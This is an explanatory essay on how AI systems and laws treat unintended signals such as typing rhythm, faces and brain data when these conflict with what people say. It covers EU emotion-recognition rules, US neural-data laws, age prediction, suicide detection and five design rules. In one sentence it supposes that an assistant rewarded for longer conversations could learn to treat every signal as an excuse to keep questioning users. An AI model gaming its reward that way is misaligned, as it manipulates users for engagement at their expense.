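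In *Pennsylvania v. Muniz* (1990), police asked a man suspected of drunk driving whether he knew the date of his sixth birthday, and he said he didn't. The Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination did not cover his slurred speech but did cover his answer, which showed that he was too confused to work out the date.

Phones have made this distinction harder to apply. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), a federal appeals court likened forcing a man to unlock his phone with his thumbprint to taking a blood sample, because unlocking the phone that way required no thought. In *United States v. Brown* (2025), another appeals court held that a suspect who unlocked his phone with his thumb on an agent's orders had in effect testified that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it.

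Brain data is even harder to fit into this division. Suppose police show a suspect photographs of ten knives, including a murder weapon that only the killer would recognise. The suspect says nothing, but electrodes pick up a response that people's brains tend to produce when they recognise something. The response is involuntary, like the alcohol in blood, and the suspect has not communicated anything. But it reveals what the suspect knows, which police would otherwise have to ask about.

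In the Supreme Court's opinion in *Schmerber v. California* (1966), Justice William Brennan suggested that lie-detector tests may really be attempts to get testimony, and that judging guilt from bodily responses, willed or not, offends the spirit of the Fifth Amendment. The Court has not decided a case about compelled brain recordings. If the privilege against self-incrimination protects only messages, the police could use electrodes to get around a suspect's silence. But if it protects whatever reveals a person's thoughts, it is hard to explain why a jury may consider a defendant's startled look.

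The legal scholar Nita Farahany argued in *Incriminating Thoughts* (2012) that evidence from neuroscience doesn't fit the two categories. She proposed four instead: evidence that identifies someone, automatic responses, recorded memories and thoughts, and utterances. Her categories describe the evidence better, but courts would still have to decide why each kind deserves protection.

The privilege restrains governments, so it doesn't stop a company from analysing its own users. It would also do little to protect the user at 3 a.m. if a prosecutor obtained the assistant's records, because the user typed everything voluntarily. The hearsay rule wouldn't help either, since Rule 801 lets lawyers use people's own statements against them. Even the deleted drafts might be admissible. The rule's drafting committee noted that people's records can be used against them whether or not they meant to show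 them to anyone.

### Europe's rules on reading emotions

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, which is personal data that software derives from someone's body or behaviour, such as an image of their face. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's guidelines interpret both settings broadly, so the ban also covers people applying for a job or to a school.

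The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, which the Commission interprets narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing fraud, and a therapeutic system has to be a certified medical device. An employer can't rely on either exception to watch for stress or burnout.

Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text. But the law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines count keystroke patterns as biometric data. If an employer supplied the 3 a.m. writing assistant, the ban would apparently cover inferring the user's emotions from their keystroke patterns, but not from their text.

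| What the assistant infers | What it infers this from | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | The words of a message or deleted draft | No |
| Sadness | The rhythm of the user's typing | Yes |
| Sadness | The user's voice | Yes |
| Tiredness | The rhythm of the user's typing | No, because fatigue counts as a physical state |

European law therefore divides signals by channel, whereas Rule 801 divides them by intention. If software infers happiness from a smile that an employee puts on for the camera, the ban applies even though the employee meant the smile to be seen. The employee's unsent draft is outside the ban, although data protection law still covers it. People can usually control their words more easily than their tone of voice, which may be a reason to treat text differently, but that reason hardly applies to a deleted draft. Language models can also infer a great deal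 from ordinary text, including things the writer never meant to reveal.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that it does, because the ban mentions only emotions, while Freshfields reads the Commission's guidelines as including intentions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

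The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, but the amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 did not change the ban. Emotion recognition elsewhere is generally lawful but counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and human oversight. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators rushed the amendment to stop these duties from starting in August 2026 as planned. They will now start on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their designs change significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

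The duty to tell people about emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026, as the amendment did not delay it. The European Commission (2026) explains in guidelines published that July that organisations using such a system must inform everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than the first exposure. This applies even if the software analyses recordings afterwards. For example, a computer game that reads players' faces could show a message before it starts. Some police uses are exempt from the duty. The AI Act doesn't require the notice to give a reason, though data protection law may.

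The Commission stresses that notice does not make an unlawful system lawful. Notice also protects people only as far as they can act on it. A player can decline to start the game, but a commuter who reads a similar notice at the only nearby station still has to catch the train.

### Neural data

Several American states now explicitly protect brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own measures in 2025. California's law covers information obtained by measuring activity in the brain or the rest of the nervous system, but excludes anything that a company infers from other data. Under this definition, an electrode recording of a person's response to a robot's mistake is neural data, but a video of the person wincing at the same mistake is not.

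The other laws differ in what they cover and what they require. Connecticut's definition of neural data includes only the central nervous system, so it doesn't cover data from a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm. Colorado requires consent only if a company uses the data, or intends to use it, to identify people, so a headset that reads moods without identifying anyone may not need consent. California lets people limit how companies use their neural data but doesn't require companies to get permission first.

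UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took a broader approach in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which its member states adopted in November 2025. It covers neural data and other data, such as eye movements, that can reveal mental states. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-therapeutic use on children, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on what governments do with it.

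If people object to others learning what is going on in their minds, it shouldn't matter whether the information came from an electrode or a camera, which favours UNESCO's approach. The state laws are easier to enforce, because it is easier for an inspector to check whether a device measures nerve activity than to find out what a company has inferred from a video. Brain recordings may also contain information that nobody can extract yet, which is a reason to be careful about storing them.

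### Accuracy and power

The AI Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban on inferring emotions. One is that the science behind emotion recognition is weak, so the software may be unreliable and discriminate against some people. This concern applies to any AI assistant that judges emotions from faces or voices. But it would weaken if the software improved, and it doesn't explain why the ban covers only work and education, since the software is no more accurate on shoppers than on employees.

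The other reason, the imbalance of power, explains the limit better. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives the example of a call centre, which may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions but not its employees'. Customers who dislike this can hang up, but employees who object may be risking their jobs.

Customers don't always have much choice either, and other laws sometimes protect them. In a 2022 case that the Future of Privacy Forum describes, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, and said that employees' interests needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position.

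Whether the argument about power applies to an AI assistant depends on what the user would lose by refusing. Someone who chose an assistant for home can switch to another, but an employee whose company requires the assistant can't, and neither can a person who has to use a chatbot to claim welfare benefits. In such cases, their agreement to the analysis is very weak evidence that they don't mind it.

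Power affects deliberate messages as well as unintended signals. A European employer generally can't use software to infer from typing rhythm how the 3 a.m. user is coping, but it can ask. An employee worried about their job has good reason to answer "I'm fine" whether or not it is true. The ban therefore leaves the employer relying on what employees say, even though they may not feel free to be honest.

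## What should an assistant do when words and signals disagree?

Since January 2026, OpenAI has checked the date of birth users give when opening an account against their behavior. It and other companies also scan conversations for signs that a user may be suicidal, even if the user hasn't asked for help.

### Guessing a user's age

ChatGPT's software estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists factors it considers, including how long the account has existed, what times of day the person is active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they talk about.

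OpenAI believes users who say they are under 18 and gives them extra protections. When users say they are adults, its age prediction can override that claim, and the company applies the protections if it isn't confident of their age. This difference is reasonable because many children have a motive to pass as adults, and the reverse is rare.

When the software reclassifies an account, OpenAI moves it to ChatGPT for Teens, a version it launched in August. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the chatbot in this version should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. It also reminds teenagers more often to take breaks, and they or their parents can set hours when it is unavailable. The user gets an email and can contest the decision through the company Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within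 seven days. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the protections and stops predicting their age.

Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* explains that Google makes similar estimates from people's searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch, and tells users when it changes their settings. Anthropic goes further because it allows only adults to use Claude. According to *Age assurance on Claude*, it disables an account that shows signs of belonging to a minor and restores it if the user passes an age check.

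One way to pass that check is to take a selfie, from which software estimates your age. The user then corrects a mistaken inference from one unintended signal by deliberately offering another, much as the child in Grice's example who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is. Some adults resent this. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the extra step bothers many of them less than being misread by a chatbot and then having to hand over more personal details.

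The age prediction also misses many minors. In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the software classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder gives a figure of roughly 100 million under-age users a week. If the rate held for all of them, the software would treat about 12 million minors as adults. OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging users on weaker evidence, but it would then misclassify more adults.

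*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a test of whether ChatGPT would move accounts registered to adults into its teen version when the user seemed to be a teenager. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, sent about 1,000 prompts in a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. A week may be too short for software that relies on long-term patterns, but that doesn't excuse ignoring a plain statement of age, especially one that a user had little reason to make up.

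### Recognising a crisis

Systems that look for suicidal users rely mostly on what people write. On Claude's website, a small model scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction. When it detects them, Anthropic shows the user a banner with sources of human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began passing ChatGPT conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. ChatGPT also uses what OpenAI calls safety summaries to recognise patterns that only become clear over several conversations.

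OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how often their models respond appropriately. OpenAI's 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, and Anthropic's, also from 2025, compare Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: conversations about suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Anthropic: a single message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
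| Anthropic: longer conversations | 56% | 86% |
| Anthropic: taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 91% |

The companies wrote these tests themselves and decided what counted as appropriate. The results also measure how well a model replies, not how many people in crisis the software finds. Claude did much better with a single clear message than with a long conversation where the risk emerged gradually. Common Sense Media (2025) found a similar pattern across four leading chatbots, which had become better at responding to explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people.

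Even explicit messages don't always have the effect users or their parents might expect. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested the alerts that OpenAI promises parents when a child may be in serious danger. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, some for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. They received four alerts in all, each on an account with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The Institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager says. If so, the system gives a pattern of behaviour more weight than a direct disclosure.

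OpenAI disputes these findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press most of the tests may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Fowler replies that although the controls can take several hours to start working, some failures came well after that. A later study by another campaign group, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, also found the alerts inconsistent. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the alerts varied across four countries, and that the share of harmful answers rose to 82% when researchers disguised risky requests.

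### What the law asks companies to notice

Laws on companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm that includes referring them to a crisis service. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human. California requires similar reminders, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

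These duties depend largely on what users express. Someone who writes "I'm fine" and pauses a lot has expressed no suicidal thoughts, so neither law clearly requires a response, even from a companion app. Because California's law relies on what an operator knows, it could also discourage companies from estimating users' ages if courts treat a confident prediction as knowledge.

Lawsuits, however, give a company a strong incentive to collect more signals, since a court may ask why it missed the warning signs. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says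 its protections for young users lead the industry. But many of the allegations concern what ChatGPT said to people, and analysing their typing rhythm would not have improved its answers.

### Why most alarms are false

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose an assistant has a million weekly users and the same share of them, 1,500 people, are in crisis. Suppose also that a detector flags 95% of the people in crisis and 1% of everyone else.

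- It correctly flags 0.95 × 1,500 = 1,425 people.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985 people.
- The probability that a flagged person is in crisis is 1,425 / 11,410, or about 12.5%.

The detector is right about 99% of users, but seven out of eight alarms are false. Whether these false alarms matter depends on what the assistant does next. If it shows a helpline number, seven people who don't need the number see it for every person who does. If it locks accounts or calls relatives, it does so by mistake in seven out of eight cases.

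Asking can improve these odds. Suppose the assistant asks everyone it has flagged whether they are thinking of harming themselves. Of those in crisis, 60% say yes, and so do 2% of the others, perhaps as a joke. Someone who says yes has an 81% chance of being in crisis. But 570 people in crisis say no, and they make up 5.5% of everyone who says no. The assistant should therefore leave the helpline number on the screen whatever people say, but it has much better grounds for doing more when they say yes.

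Pauses and deleted drafts are much weaker evidence than this detector's output. If they were three times as common among people in crisis as among others, they would raise the probability of a crisis from 0.15% to about 0.45%. A probability that low might justify a kind word to the 3 a.m. user, but it would hardly justify phoning their family.

### Five rules and four people

When someone's unintended signals contradict their words, an assistant could follow any of five rules. It could weigh both as evidence, ignore the signals, use them only as a reason to ask a question, let them make it more cautious but never more permissive, or use them only with the person's prior consent. The cases of four people show how these rules differ.

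The 3 a.m. user writes "I'm fine, just fix the letter." A 40-year-old maths teacher asks a chatbot so many questions about school homework that it classifies her as a minor. A chess player told his assistant on Sunday that he wants to stop using it after midnight, but at 1 a.m. on Tuesday he asks it about openings. A man with a severe brain injury, who cannot speak, sign or point, tightens his face while a robot feeds him.

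| Rule | 3 a.m. user | Teacher | Chess player | Man who cannot speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything as evidence | May decide the user isn't fine and act on it | Treats her stated age as one clue among many | Estimates whether he wants sleep or chess more | Responds to what this expression has usually meant |
| Ignore leaks | Fixes the letter | Believes her | Answers him | Keeps feeding him |
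| Let leaks prompt only a question | Fixes the letter and asks if the user wants other help | Asks her age and accepts the answer | Reminds him, then asks whether to go on | Asks something he can't answer |
| Let leaks only add caution | Fixes the letter but avoids anything risky | Restricts her account | Answers him but doesn't suggest more | Stops feeding him |
| Use leaks only with prior consent | Fixes the letter | Believes her, unless she agreed to age prediction | Does what he agreed to on Sunday | Needs someone else's consent |

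### Weighing everything or ignoring leaks

Weighing all the signals together works only if designers know how reliable each one is and how people will change their behaviour once the system responds to it. This approach gives words no authority beyond their value as evidence. It suits the man who cannot speak, because the robot can learn over many meals, with a carer's help, that he tightens his face when the food is too hot.

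The rule serves the teacher badly. Because most fourteen-year-olds would also claim to be adults, her insistence that she is 40 may hardly change the software's estimate of her age. A defender of the rule would say that the system should then look for better evidence, such as an ID, and count her annoyance as a harm. That would help her, but the chess player is harder to help. As with Alice and her cake, a longer record won't show whether he has changed his mind or just can't stop, so the designers have to decide whether Sunday's wish or Tuesday's counts as his own.

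Ignoring leaks avoids that problem by leaving people to say what they want. This assumes that they can say it and that the decision is theirs to make. The rule doesn't require estimating how reliable leaks are, gives nobody a reason to fake them, and gives a manipulative system less to exploit. But under this rule, a thirteen-year-old who types a false birth year gets the adult version, and the robot keeps feeding a man who may be choking.

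Supporters could answer that companies should ask everyone for proof of age, since showing an ID is a deliberate act. But every adult would then have to give up some privacy so that software didn't misread a few of them. Supporters could also say that a human carer should feed the man. That may well be right, but the carer would be reading his face too, so this is an argument against having robots feed people, not against relying on unintended signals.

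### Asking or holding back

If an assistant may respond to unintended signals only by asking a question, the signals need to be reliable enough to justify an interruption, and the person's answer decides what happens next. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar rule, that inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions. This approach works well when a user wants a letter fixed at 3 a.m. The assistant fixes the letter, asks whether the user would like help with anything else, and drops the subject if the answer is no.

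Asking people what they meant works badly when they have a reason to lie. A thirteen-year-old who gave a false birth date will give the same age again, which is why age checks require proof. The chess player may press "carry on" every night without reading the reminder. And an assistant that developers reward for longer conversations could learn to see unintended signals everywhere, since each one is an excuse to ask a question.

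Defenders would limit the assistant to one question about each matter and make sure that it gains nothing from the reply. They can accept that the chess player's answer is his to give, even if he regrets it in the morning. The robot can ask the man who cannot speak without using words, by holding the spoon a little way off and seeing whether he leans towards it or turns away. If he can do either on purpose, he is communicating deliberately, and the robot had only failed to give him a way to do so.

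The cautious rule gives leaks more power than this, but only to restrict what the system does, since permission to do more must come from a message. People therefore can't gain access by faking a leak, although they can still gain it by hiding one, as a teenager might by never mentioning school. The rule can work with unreliable signals as long as holding back does little harm.

ChatGPT's age prediction roughly follows this rule, since a user's behaviour can add restrictions and an adult can remove them by verifying their age. But OpenAI also says that an account leaves the teen version if ChatGPT "determines" that the user is 18 or older. If a new prediction can do that without proof of age, behaviour can remove restrictions too. The 12% error rate alarmed people inside OpenAI for a similar reason. The company was planning an "adult mode" with erotic content, and a minor whose behaviour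 looked adult might have gained access.

Holding back can do harm, though. The teacher may need frank material on eating disorders for a pupil she is worried about. The man may go hungry if the robot stops at every grimace. If he shivers, the robot can't fetch a blanket, because that would be doing more, not holding back. It is also unclear what caution requires when a teenager seems suicidal, since telling a parent could save the teenager or, in a violent home, put them in danger.

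Defenders can reply that caution should only limit the system's own actions, so contacting a parent would need some other authority, such as a law or an earlier agreement. Defenders would also make restrictions easy to lift. The teacher who was restricted because she helped children with fractions can lift the restriction with a selfie, but she then has to give the company's contractor a picture of her face.

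### Agreeing in advance

A consent rule lets people judge for themselves whether a signal is reliable enough to use. It assumes that they understand what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. ChatGPT already has a feature of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that users can name one adult whom the company may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has to accept within a week. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them.

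The chess player benefits most from this rule. On Sunday he can tell the assistant to stop answering him after midnight, and to make him wait until morning before changing that instruction. When he protests at 1 a.m., the assistant can refuse because of his earlier instruction. Since he can change it in the morning, a choice he makes on one bad evening won't bind him for long. The 3 a.m. user could ask for check-ins in the same way, or say they never want any.

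But people tend to make such arrangements only if they expect trouble, so the rule doesn't help someone in their first crisis. A thirteen-year-old posing as an adult has no reason to agree to age prediction, and the man who cannot speak may be unable to agree to anything. Defenders of the rule can propose letting parents consent for children and guardians for adults who lack capacity, though a guardian may care more about a quick meal than a comfortable one. They can also allow exceptions for emergencies, as doctors do with unconscious patients.

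An emergency exception still depends on recognising emergencies, and a detector that raises seven false alarms for every correct one is not enough by itself. At OpenAI, even when the user has agreed to an alert, trained staff review every case before the company notifies a trusted contact. IT Brief New Zealand reports that they aim to finish in under an hour.
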